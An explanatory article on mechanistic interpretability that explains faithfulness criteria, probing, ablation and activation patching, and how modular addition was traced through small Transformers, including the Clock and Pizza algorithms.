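# Faithful Mechanistic Accounts of Algorithms Learned by Transformers

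## What is a mechanistic account, and what would make it faithful?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of machine learning, try to reverse-engineer trained neural networks. They use the numbers inside a network to work out which steps lead from an input to an output. Today they most often study Transformers, the type of network behind large language models. Engineers choose a Transformer's architecture, which fixes the pattern of additions and multiplications, but they don't write the procedure it follows. That procedure comes from training, which adjusts the numbers in the pattern until the outputs are good.

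A mechanistic account is a proposed description of the algorithm a network uses, in terms a person could follow, together with a claim about which parts of the network carry out each step. Anyone with a copy of the trained network can compute every number in it exactly, change any of them and run it again. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that complete knowledge of the arithmetic does not amount to understanding the system. An account can also predict a network's answers very well and still describe a different procedure from the one the network uses.

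### The parts of a Transformer

A Transformer processes a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or other symbols from a fixed list. The description below follows *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

The embedding first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. The network also takes in information about where that position is in the sequence. Each later layer takes the current residual stream as input and adds its result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have added so far. The stream carries information between layers but does no processing itself. One layer adds something along a certain direction, and a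 much later layer can read it.

The layers come in blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer, usually called an MLP (for "multilayer perceptron"). Write $x_t$ for the residual stream at position $t$ as it enters a block. Leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the block computes

$$u_t = x_t + \mathrm{Attn}(x)_t, \qquad x'_t = u_t + \mathrm{MLP}(u_t).$$

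The attention layer takes in the stream at many positions, while the MLP takes in only the stream at position $t$. Information therefore moves between positions through attention alone. An attention layer consists of several heads that run side by side. For a given position $t$, a head compares a "query" vector computed at $t$ with a "key" vector computed at each position $j$ (in language models, only positions up to $t$), and turns the resulting scores into proportions $A_{tj}$ that sum to one. It then adds to the stream at $t$ the vector

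$$\sum_j A_{tj}\, W_O W_V\, x_j,$$

where $W_V$ and $W_O$ are matrices that training has fixed. The proportions determine where the information comes from. The product $W_O W_V$ determines which part of it the head copies and in which direction it lands.

The MLP multiplies the vector at one position by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each entry (ReLU, for instance, replaces negative numbers with zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the size of the residual stream. The entries of the vector between the two multiplications are the layer's neurons, and there are typically four times as many neurons as residual stream dimensions. After the last block, the unembedding matrix converts the residual stream into logits, one score for each possible output. A final step converts these scores into probabilities.

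All these numbers are either weights or activations. Weights are the entries of the matrices, which are fixed by training and stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the network computes for a particular input: the residual stream, the neurons, the logits, and also the proportions $A_{tj}$, which the literature confusingly calls "attention weights". According to Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a language model that adapts to examples in its prompt stores a general procedure in its weights and what it has extracted from the current prompt in its activations. An account of a learned algorithm has to cover both, because the algorithm's rules are in the weights and the values it computes are in the activations.

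Rotating the residual stream, along with all the matrices that interact with it, would not change the network's behaviour. We therefore have no reason to expect a single entry of the vector to hold a meaningful quantity, so researchers often look for a direction instead, meaning a weighted combination of many entries.

### Same function, different algorithm

A function pairs inputs with outputs, and many algorithms can compute the same function. Olah (2025) uses the classic example of sorting to make this point about neural networks in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*. Bubble sort runs along a list, swapping neighbours whenever the left one is larger, and repeats until there is nothing left to swap. Selection sort finds the smallest item and swaps it into first place, then does the same with the smallest of the rest for second place, and so on.

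| | Bubble sort | Selection sort |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 4 1 2 | 3 4 1 2 |
| After one pass | 3 1 2 4 | 1 4 3 2 |
| After two passes | 1 2 3 4 | 1 2 3 4 |

Only the middle row shows which method ran. Olah remarks that forcing two sorting algorithms to have the same memory state after every step would probably force them to be the same algorithm. This is why intermediate quantities, the values an algorithm computes between input and output, are such strong evidence.

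A mechanistic account can divide an algorithm into finer or coarser steps, and that division is a choice. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) describes bubble sort at three levels of detail. The first version has a separate variable for every comparison. The second drops the comparisons and keeps only the list after each pass. The third merges all the passes into one step from the unsorted list to the sorted one. All three correctly describe the same process, but the third would be just as correct for selection sort. An account therefore has to specify its level of detail before anyone can judge whether it is faithful.

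The same framework defines an account precisely. An account needs variables, each with a range of possible values, an operation that computes each variable from others, and a map from both to parts of the network. In one of Geiger and colleagues' examples, the task is to look at two pairs of shapes and answer "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. The obvious algorithm uses two intermediate variables to record whether each pair matches, then checks whether their values agree. An alignment map assigns a group of activations to each variable, with a rule for translating their values ("when these four neurons are in this state, the first pair matches"), and leaves out activations that correspond to nothing in the algorithm. The operations must also be located in the network. For example, certain neurons might compare the two shapes in a pair, and an attention head might move the result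 to where later computation uses it. Without such a map, a researcher has described a way to solve the task but has not made any claim about the network.

### What "faithful" can mean

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an interpretation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the interpretation. Their example of the worst case is a judge who is given a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. They argue that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement, because people who could recognise the right explanation on sight would already understand the model.

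Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that the definition leaves open what a model's "reasoning process" is and how to compare two such processes. They found that many existing tests relied on the unstated assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Models that reason in the same way do make the same predictions, but the sorting example shows that models can also make the same predictions while reasoning differently.

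They also proposed asking how faithful an interpretation is, for which tasks and over which inputs, rather than treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any interpretation simplifies, so it will depart from what the model does on some inputs, and a strict standard would reject every interpretation. Claims of faithfulness also differ in kind, depending on what one compares.

The weakest claim is that the account gives the same outputs as the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this behavioural faithfulness, and a table listing every input with its output achieves it perfectly. LIME, which fits a simple model to a network's behaviour near one input, is designed only for this kind of faithfulness. Geiger and colleagues note that LIME's proponents see a benefit in its giving the same explanation for two networks that behave alike but differ internally.

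A stronger claim is that the account also computes the same intermediate quantities as the network. This is close to what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanatory faithfulness, which requires the activations that the account predicts at each layer to closely match the real ones over a given distribution of inputs. The lookup table fails this test, and so does selection sort as an account of bubble sort. An account that passes can still be wrong. A network could work out whether each pair of shapes matches, store both verdicts, and then produce its answer from a memorised list of four-shape combinations without using the verdicts. The two-verdict account would predict every intermediate value correctly but misdescribe how the network produces its answer.

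The strongest claim is that the network uses its weights as the account describes, with every component doing the job assigned to it. The nearest formal definition is the "compositional faithfulness" of Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*. It requires that one can rebuild each component's function from the explanation of that component alone. If $f$ is what the component computes and $\hat f$ is the rebuilt version, then

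$$d(f, \hat f) \le \epsilon$$

must hold for every component that the account explains, where $d$ is a chosen measure of distance and $\epsilon$ a tolerance. This excludes empty descriptions. "This layer is a mathematical function" is true of any layer, and nobody could rebuild one from it.

Gauderis and colleagues hold that their condition includes the two weaker ones, since correct parts in the correct arrangement reproduce the whole. This is clearly true when the tolerance is zero and every component is explained. When the tolerance is above zero, small errors in early components can grow as they pass through later ones, so researchers still need to check the output even if each component matches well. Whether a component matches its rebuilt version also depends on the inputs, since the two may agree on ordinary data but differ when a researcher alters the activations that feed into them.

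"Same use of the weights" must refer to what the weights do, not to their numerical values. Olah observes that one can reorder a layer's neurons, or scale up a neuron's incoming weights and scale down its outgoing ones to compensate, without changing what the layer computes.

*Believe it or Not*, by Singhal and Kumar, investigates whether the reasoning a language model writes before its answer matches its actual decision process. This is a different question from whether a mechanistic account is faithful, because it concerns text that the model produces, not an account that a researcher proposes.

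### Reading, removing and swapping activations

Researchers test accounts mainly with three tools. To see how the tools differ, suppose a Transformer has learned the task with the two pairs of shapes and gives its answer at a final position after the four shapes. Someone proposes that a particular attention head carries the result for the first pair to that position.

A probe is a simple model trained to predict a quantity from activations. The researcher would run the network on a few thousand inputs, recording the head's output vector $h$ and whether the first pair matched. She would then fit a vector $w$ and a number $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ is positive for matching pairs and negative for the others, and check the rule on fresh inputs. High accuracy would mean that whether the pair matched can be predicted from $h$, but Zhao warns that a probe may correlate with a concept that the model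 does not use. The probe should also be simple, because a complex one could extract the identities of the two shapes from $h$ and do the comparison itself.

Ablation tests whether the network needs the component. The researcher replaces the head's contribution with something else and measures how much performance drops, much as neuroscientists infer the function of a brain region from the effects of damage to it. The result depends on the replacement. For example, the head might add 5.2 along one direction when the first pair matches and 4.8 when it does not, with each case making up half of the inputs.

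- Zero ablation puts in 0. This deletes the verdict, but it also deletes a steady contribution of about 5 that later layers may rely on, so performance could collapse for reasons unrelated to the verdict.
- Mean ablation puts in the average, 5.0. The steady part survives, although the head never produces this value on any real input.
- Resampling ablation puts in the head's value on another input drawn at random, so 5.2 or 4.8. The value is realistic, but half the time it happens to be the correct one, and the researcher has to average over many draws.

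Researchers also do the reverse and ablate everything outside a chosen circuit, a subset of components and connections said to carry out the behaviour. A faithfulness score then measures how well the circuit alone reproduces the full model's output. Geiger and colleagues caution that both forms of ablation provide evidence about whether a model uses a concept but leave open how it uses it.

Activation patching copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another. Take a "clean" input of square, square, circle, circle, for which the answer is true, and a "corrupted" input of square, triangle, circle, circle, for which it is false. The researcher runs the network on the corrupted input but replaces the head's output with the one from the clean run. As a measure $m$ she can use the logit for "true" minus the logit for "false", and express the effect as a share of the gap between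 the two runs:

$$\rho = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

If $m$ is 4 on the clean run, −4 on the corrupted run and 2 after the patch, then $\rho = 6/8 = 0.75$, and the patch has restored three quarters of the difference.

That would fit the proposal, but it would equally fit a head that carries the identity of the second shape, since that shape was a square in the clean run and a triangle in the corrupted run. Patching in the head's output from triangle, triangle, circle, circle separates the two possibilities. If the head carries the verdict, the patch should push the answer to "true", but if it carries the second shape, the patch should change nothing, because that shape was already a triangle in the corrupted run. The interchange intervention extends this idea by making the same swap in the network and in the proposed algorithm,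 then checking whether both respond in the same way.

A patch that has no effect is harder to interpret. The head may be irrelevant, or a second head may carry the same information and outweigh the change. The copied activation may also not fit the rest of the corrupted run, so later layers receive a combination of values that no real input produces.

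## How was modular addition traced through a Transformer's weights and activations?

The best-studied account of a learned algorithm describes how a small Transformer adds two numbers modulo 113. This means adding them and keeping the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained this network and worked out how it adds. They proposed a formula for every stage between input and output, then looked for each formula in the weights or activations.

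### The network and its training

The input has three tokens: two numbers $a$ and $b$, each from 0 to 112, and an equals sign. The network's answer is the number with the largest logit at the equals sign. The network has one block with four attention heads, 512 ReLU neurons and a 128-dimensional residual stream. Nanda and colleagues left out layer normalisation.

There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them and kept the rest for testing. Training lowered the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct answer, while weight decay steadily pulled all the weights towards zero.

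By about 1,400 epochs (passes through the training questions), the network had memorised the training set but still did badly on the test questions. Test accuracy climbed to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 epochs. This late and sudden generalisation is known as grokking. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reports that a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before leaving on holiday.

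Grokking is another case of one function with two algorithms. The network answers the training questions correctly both before and after it groks, but it can answer new ones only afterward, so its algorithm must have changed.

### Addition as rotation

The proposed algorithm places the numbers around a circle by turning $a$ into the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ and the frequency $k$ is a whole number. With $k = 1$, the numbers 0 to 112 go round the circle once; with $k = 14$, they go round 14 times. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. The algorithm needs no separate step to take the remainder, because adding 113 to a number adds $k$ full turns to its angle and brings it back to the same point.

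The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, and the algorithm has three steps.

1. The embedding looks up $\cos(wa)$, $\sin(wa)$, $\cos(wb)$ and $\sin(wb)$.
2. The attention layer and the MLP combine them into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$

3. The output weights give each possible answer $c$ the logit

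$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc).$$

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns, so the logit is largest for the $c$ that equals $a+b$ modulo 113. The third step is only a weighted sum, because $\cos(wc)$ and $\sin(wc)$ are constants for each answer and can be stored in the weights. The second step is harder because it multiplies quantities that depend on the input.

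A smaller modulus makes this easy to follow by hand. Take modulus 5 with $k = 1$, so that each unit is worth 72°, and add $a = 3$ and $b = 4$. The angles are 216° and 288°. Their cosines are −0.81 and 0.31, and their sines are −0.59 and −0.95. The second step gives

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = (-0.81)(0.31) - (-0.59)(-0.95) = -0.81,$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = (-0.59)(0.31) + (-0.81)(-0.95) = 0.59.$$

These are the cosine and sine of 144°, which is where the number 2 sits on the circle. The third step compares this point with every possible answer:

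| Answer $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

The largest logit is at 2, and 3 + 4 = 7 does leave a remainder of 2.

With modulus 5, the correct answer's logit is 0.69 higher than that of the best wrong answer. With modulus 113, the points on the circle are much closer together, and the gap is only $1 - \cos(2\pi/113)$, or about 0.0015. Changing the frequency does not widen it. Because 113 is prime, a new frequency only rearranges the numbers among the same 113 points, so each number still has a close neighbour on both sides. The network could widen the gap by scaling up its logits, but a gap of 10 would take a factor of about 6,500, and weight decay penalizes large weights.

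Adding the scores from several frequencies solves this, because a wrong answer that scores almost as high as the correct one at one frequency usually scores much lower at another. At $k = 14$, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. At $k = 35$ the same answer scores −0.990, so its total is close to zero, while the correct answer's total is 2. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

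### Finding the steps in the network

Nanda and colleagues first noticed that almost everything in the network was periodic. They made this precise with the discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites any list of 113 numbers as a constant plus sine and cosine waves at 56 frequencies. (Frequencies $k$ and $113-k$ give the same waves.) For each dimension of the residual stream, the embedding matrix holds a list of 113 numbers, one for each possible input. An arbitrary lookup table would need waves at all 56 frequencies. In the trained network, only six had more than negligible size, and later parts of the network used five of those, which they call the key frequencies.

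In the attention layer, the equals sign pays almost no attention to itself (0.1% to 0.4% on average), so each head divides its attention between $a$ and $b$. The share going to $a$ closely follows

$$\tfrac12 + \alpha\,(\cos wa - \cos wb) + \beta\,(\sin wa - \sin wb),$$

with a single key frequency per head. This formula accounts for 98% to 99% of the variance in each head's attention, meaning that it reproduces nearly all of the variation across inputs. Nanda and colleagues could also explain where the formula comes from. The weights give each number a score that follows a wave, and the network turns the difference between the two scores into a proportion with an S-shaped function. Over the range the network uses, that function is nearly a straight line. Replacing it with a real straight line slightly improved the test loss, from $2.41 \times 10^{-7}$ to $2.12 \times 10^{-7}$.

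A head multiplies its attention proportions by the vectors it copies. If the proportion contains $\cos wa$ and the copied vector contains $\cos wb$, the result contains $\cos wa \cos wb$, which is one of the products the second step needs. Two heads do this, one at frequency 35 and the other at 52. The other two heads copy nearly the same information and have opposite attention patterns, so whatever one takes from $a$, the other takes from $b$. Together, they add larger copies of both embeddings to the residual stream. The products at frequencies 14, 41 and 42 must therefore come mainly from the MLP.

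Most neurons fit the account too. Nanda and colleagues approximated each neuron's activation by a weighted sum of $\cos wa$, $\sin wa$, $\cos wb$, $\sin wb$ and products of two such terms, all at one key frequency. For 433 of the 512 neurons, the approximation explained more than 85% of the variance.

The clearest evidence comes from the last step. The residual stream also carries information past the MLP directly to the output, but the network hardly needs this route: replacing it with its average left accuracy unchanged and raised the loss only to $7.25 \times 10^{-7}$. To a good approximation, then, the logits are the neuron activations multiplied by one matrix, $W_L$, which combines the MLP's second matrix with the unembedding. This matrix has 113 rows and 512 columns, so it could read up to 113 independent directions in the neurons. It reads about ten, a cosine and a sine direction for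 each key frequency:

$$W_L \approx \sum_{k} \cos(w_k)\,u_k^{\top} + \sin(w_k)\,v_k^{\top}.$$

Here $\cos(w_k)$ stands for the list of values $\cos(w_k c)$ over all answers $c$, and $u_k$ and $v_k$ are directions in the space of neurons. The part of the matrix that this formula leaves out has under 0.55% of the full matrix's size.

If the account is right, the neurons' activity along $u_k$ should be proportional to $\cos(w_k(a+b))$. Along $u_{14}$, Nanda and colleagues measured a coefficient of 44.6 for the product of the two cosines and −43.6 for the product of the two sines, plus smaller terms. These coefficients are nearly equal in size and opposite in sign, as the trigonometric identity requires. Along each of the ten directions, a multiple of the predicted cosine or sine explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance. This is stronger evidence than a probe would give, because the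 directions come from the weights that produce the logits.

The logits also match. A sum of five cosines, with one fitted coefficient for each key frequency, explains 95% of the variance across more than 1.4 million logits. On its own, this fit would support only a claim about the model's outputs.

### Removing what the account leaves out

Nanda and colleagues then tested whether the network needs the parts that their account describes, and whether it can do without the rest.

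| Change to the network | Test loss |
|---|---|
| None | $2.41 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Replace 433 neurons with their fitted formulas | $2.48 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Keep only the $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$ parts of the neurons | $5.54 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons | $1.19 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | $7.24 \times 10^{-8}$ |

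Without the ten directions, the network does worse than guessing uniformly among the 113 answers, which gives a loss of about 4.73. Removing any one key frequency from the logits also raised the loss significantly, but removing any other frequency did not.

Several of these changes improved the network, which suggests that the discarded parts are mostly noise. But it also means that the real network computes something extra that slightly hurts its answers, and a description of the clean algorithm leaves this out. The differences are tiny in absolute terms, since every loss under $10^{-6}$ in the table corresponds to near-certainty in the correct answer.

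The changes also test different claims. Filtering the logits tests only the form of the output, so any network whose logits had this form would pass. Removing the ten directions goes further by showing that the network relies on particular quantities in its neurons. Replacing neurons with fitted formulas shows that the formulas are accurate enough to preserve the answers, but it does not explain how a ReLU neuron comes to follow such a formula.

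### Watching the algorithm form

Once they knew the key frequencies, Nanda and colleagues defined two measures of how much the network was already using those frequencies earlier in training.

Restricted loss is the loss after removing everything from the logits except a constant and the waves in $a+b$ at the key frequencies. If it is low, the Fourier algorithm is enough to solve the addition problems on its own.

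Excluded loss is the opposite measure, the loss on the training questions after removing only the key frequencies. Memorised answers should be spread over many frequencies, so this removal should leave them mostly intact. If excluded loss is high, the network depends on the Fourier algorithm even for questions it once memorised.

Up to epoch 1,400, excluded loss fell along with training loss, so the network was learning the training questions without the key frequencies. From 1,400 to 9,400, training and test loss were both flat, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. The network was gradually shifting from memorised answers to the Fourier algorithm while its accuracy stayed the same. Test loss fell suddenly only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when the weights also shrank sharply. Nanda and colleagues conclude that the algorithm was in place well before grokking, and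 that test performance jumped when weight decay removed the memorised answers that had been interfering with it.

Experiments with weight decay support this. Without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, the network never grokked and excluded loss did not rise. The amount of training data also mattered. Networks trained on at least 60% of the questions generalised straight away, while those trained on 10% or 20% had not generalised after 40,000 epochs.

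Both measures can be computed only after training, because the key frequencies come from the finished network. Nanda and colleagues say they cannot predict when a network will grok.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the early stage somewhat differently. It studies simpler networks, with one layer of neurons and no attention, trained to add modulo 23. These networks also memorised first and then generalised in two stages, but waves were already growing inside their neurons during memorisation, as a noisy version of the final solution. The paper also explains how each neuron ends up with one frequency. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of all the frequencies. The frequency that starts out large, with input and output waves that happen to line up well, grows fastest and comes to dominate. The paper proves this for neurons that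 square their input and start with small weights. If something similar happens in Transformers, it would explain why the key frequencies look arbitrary.

### Other networks

The key frequencies change between training runs. Nanda and colleagues repeated the experiment from four other random starting points and found three or four key frequencies each time, mostly different ones. Removing the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, while removing everything else lowered it.

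They also varied the amount of data, the number of layers and the modulus, and concluded that every network that used weight decay and generalised had learned some version of the algorithm. However, the sum of cosines fit some networks less well than others. It explained only 63.9% of the variance in the logits of a network trained on 80% of the questions, and 71% to 74% in networks trained with light dropout, which randomly switches off neurons, instead of weight decay.

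Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, reproduced the modulo-113 result and showed that it is a special case of a more general algorithm. In their account, the network represents each input number as a rotation matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. Replacing rotations with other matrices lets the same method combine other objects, such as reorderings of five items. They say that one can follow the modular addition computation "faithfully" through the Transformer's activations and weights. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), later work calls the algorithm "clock" and has found that different training settings can produce different mechanisms.

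### How do ReLU neurons multiply?

In a later review of *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, the 2022 post that first presented this work, Nanda acknowledged that the researchers did not fully understand even this small model. For example, 79 neurons fit no single-frequency formula well. The biggest gap is in the second step of the algorithm. Nanda and colleagues knew the MLP's inputs and outputs, but they had not explained how a layer of ReLU neurons produces products when each neuron only takes a weighted sum and replaces negative results with zero.

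It would be easy to explain if the neurons squared their input instead, because

$$(\cos wa + \cos wb)^2 = \cos^2 wa + \cos^2 wb + 2\cos wa\cos wb.$$

The last term is a product. ReLU partly resembles squaring, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \tfrac12 x + \tfrac12|x|$, and $|x|$, like $x^2$, treats positive and negative inputs alike. He and colleagues tested how much this matters by training a network with ReLU and then swapping in other functions without retraining. The network still got every answer right with $|x|$ or $x^2$, but its accuracy fell to about 4%, roughly chance for modulus 23, with $x$ or $x^3$, which change sign with their input.

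Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked out what the whole layer does. They used one-layer Transformers that add modulo 59 and fixed the attention so that it always gives equal weight to $a$ and $b$. All the multiplication then has to happen in the MLP. Each neuron works mainly at one frequency and has its own phase $\phi_i$, a shift that determines where its wave starts. Its input is approximately proportional to

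$$\cos(wa + \phi_i) + \cos(wb + \phi_i) = 2\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2} + \phi_i\right).$$

The sum $a+b$ is already present, but at half the required frequency. Yip and colleagues explained the next step using the weights. Each neuron's effect on the logit for answer $c$ follows $\cos(wc + 2\phi_i)$, with twice the phase of the neuron's input.

Leaving aside the factor with $a-b$ for the moment, a neuron contributes $\mathrm{ReLU}[\cos(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2} + \phi_i)]\cos(wc + 2\phi_i)$ to the logit. The phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up the neurons is like estimating the area under a curve with narrow rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, and the total approximates an integral:

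$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2} + \phi\right)\right]\cos(wc + 2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac23\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The right-hand side is the logit that the algorithm needs. To see why the integral gives this result, write $\theta = \tfrac{w(a+b)}{2} + \phi$ and $\delta = w(a+b-c)$. The second factor becomes

$$\cos(2\theta - \delta) = \cos 2\theta\cos\delta + \sin 2\theta\sin\delta.$$

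The sine part cancels, because $\mathrm{ReLU}[\cos\theta]$ is the same for $\theta$ and $-\theta$ while $\sin 2\theta$ changes sign. ReLU removes the half of the circle where $\cos\theta$ is negative, which leaves

$$\cos\delta \int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2} \cos\theta\cos 2\theta\,d\theta = \tfrac23\cos\delta.$$

Without ReLU, the integral would run over the full circle and equal zero. The product appears only in the sum over many neurons with different phases.

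In the main network that Yip and colleagues studied, the sum over neurons differed from the exact integral by 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. They could also guarantee upper bounds of 48% to 70% on this error from the weights alone, without running the network on every input. These bounds are loose because they assume the curve is always as steep as it can be, but they are still below the 100% error of estimating the integral as zero.

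The factor with $a-b$ has so far dropped out, and it creates a weakness. It multiplies the logits by $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$, so for some pairs of numbers a frequency contributes almost nothing. Yip and colleagues therefore expected the logits to shrink for those pairs, but a formula without the factor fitted better, explaining 98% of the variance against 86%. They traced the difference to a small second wave in each neuron, usually at twice the main frequency. Its contribution to the logits is proportional to

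$$-\cos(w(a-b))\cos(w(a+b-c)),$$

which favours the correct answer most when the main contribution vanishes. The integral alone was a good description of most of what the neurons did, but it gave the wrong form for the logits until this smaller wave was included.

The pattern was common in other training runs but not universal. In 100 of 151 networks, every neuron had the same main frequency on its input and output sides. Of those 100, 78 closely matched the doubled phase at every key frequency, and 54 met a test for roughly even spacing of the phases.

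Researchers have also proved that networks built this way can add. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) shows that a ReLU network with cosine weights and random phases gives the correct answer with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves a similar result for cosine waves and for square waves, which jump between two values. Because both kinds of wave work, researchers can't tell from such a proof which one a trained network uses and have to look at its weights.

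The integral also does not apply unchanged to the modulo-113 network. That network's attention varies with the input, and two of its heads form products before the MLP, so its MLP neurons receive different inputs from those Yip and colleagues analysed.

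## Can rival algorithms fit the same evidence?

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued that fixing a Transformer's attention, a seemingly small design change, leads the network to learn a different algorithm. They trained one-layer Transformers to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with attention that always gives equal weight to the two numbers. They compared one network of each kind in detail. Both got every answer right and placed the numbers around circles in their embeddings. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the network with ordinary attention adds angles, as Nanda and colleagues had described for the modulo-113 network. They named this algorithm the Clock and the other network's algorithm the Pizza.

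### Clock and Pizza

The Pizza algorithm averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. The midpoint has the coordinates

$$\tfrac12(\cos wa + \cos wb) = \cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right),$$
$$\tfrac12(\sin wa + \sin wb) = \cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\sin\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

The factor with $a-b$ sets the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the sum $a+b$ sets its direction. A negative factor moves the midpoint to the opposite side of the centre. All pairs with the same sum therefore lie on one line through the centre, and the lines for different sums divide the disc into thin slices, like a pizza.

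The direction is only half the angle that the network needs. To find the answer, the network has to double the angle and ignore which side of the centre the point is on. Absolute values do both, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. With $t = w(a+b)/2$, this gives

$$\tfrac12|\cos wa + \cos wb| - \tfrac12|\sin wa + \sin wb| \approx \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b)).$$

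Repeating the calculation with the axes turned by 45° gives the matching sine. The output weights then combine the two as in the Clock, so the algorithms produce almost the same logits:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The Clock has to multiply quantities that depend on the input, which attention can do. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which two ReLU neurons can compute. Zhong and colleagues found that real networks use a more complicated combination than the formula above. Yip and colleagues later found one such combination, an integral, in networks with fixed attention, and it has the same factor containing $a-b$.

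This factor makes the Pizza algorithm unreliable for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8. The pairs have different sums, 8 and 10, but both have their midpoint at the centre, so nothing computed from the midpoint alone can tell them apart. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still get weak logits. The network compensates by using several frequencies, each with different weak pairs. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the fixed-attention network to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%.

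Two measurements help tell the algorithms apart. Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly a logit responds to small changes in the embeddings of $a$ and $b$. In the Pizza, only the sum of the embeddings matters, so the responses are the same. In the Clock, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other, so the responses generally differ. Distance irrelevance is the spread of the correct answer's logit among pairs with the same $a-b$, divided by its spread over all pairs. A low value means that $a-b$ largely determines the logit, as expected for the Pizza.

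| | Ordinary attention | Fixed attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 33.36% | 99.37% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |

With one circle isolated, the Pizza formula also explained about 99% of the variance in the fixed-attention network's logits, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

Zhong and colleagues then trained networks with mixtures of fixed and ordinary attention. As the share of ordinary attention rose, the measurements switched sharply from Pizza values to Clock values, and wider networks switched at a higher share. Some networks fell in between, perhaps because they used the Clock at some frequencies and the Pizza at others. Only 34% of the one-layer networks had circular embeddings, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. They left the networks without circular embeddings for later study, so Clock and Pizza may not be the only candidates.

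### One algorithm or two?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* treats the Clock and the Pizza as two ways of carrying out one abstract algorithm, modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem. According to this theorem, if a modulus is a product of factors that share no divisor greater than 1, the remainders for those factors identify any number below the modulus. For example, 91 is 7 × 13. The numbers that leave remainder 3 after division by 7 are 3, 10, 17 and so on, and those that leave remainder 10 after division by 13 are 10, 23, 36 and so on. Below 91, only 10 is on both lists. Each list is a coset, a set of numbers that leave the same remainder after division by one of the factors.

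A neuron whose input follows a wave can pick out a coset. With modulus 66 and frequency 11, the wave repeats every 6 numbers, so the neuron gives the same value to all numbers with the same remainder modulo 6. Modulus 67 has no such cosets because 67 is prime, but a wave of frequency 11 still repeats about every 6.09 numbers. If the wave peaks at 0, it is also high at 6 and slightly lower at 12. The paper calls such a set of numbers an approximate coset. In the abstract algorithm, each frequency narrows the answer down to an approximate coset, and adding the logits finds the number that fits them all.

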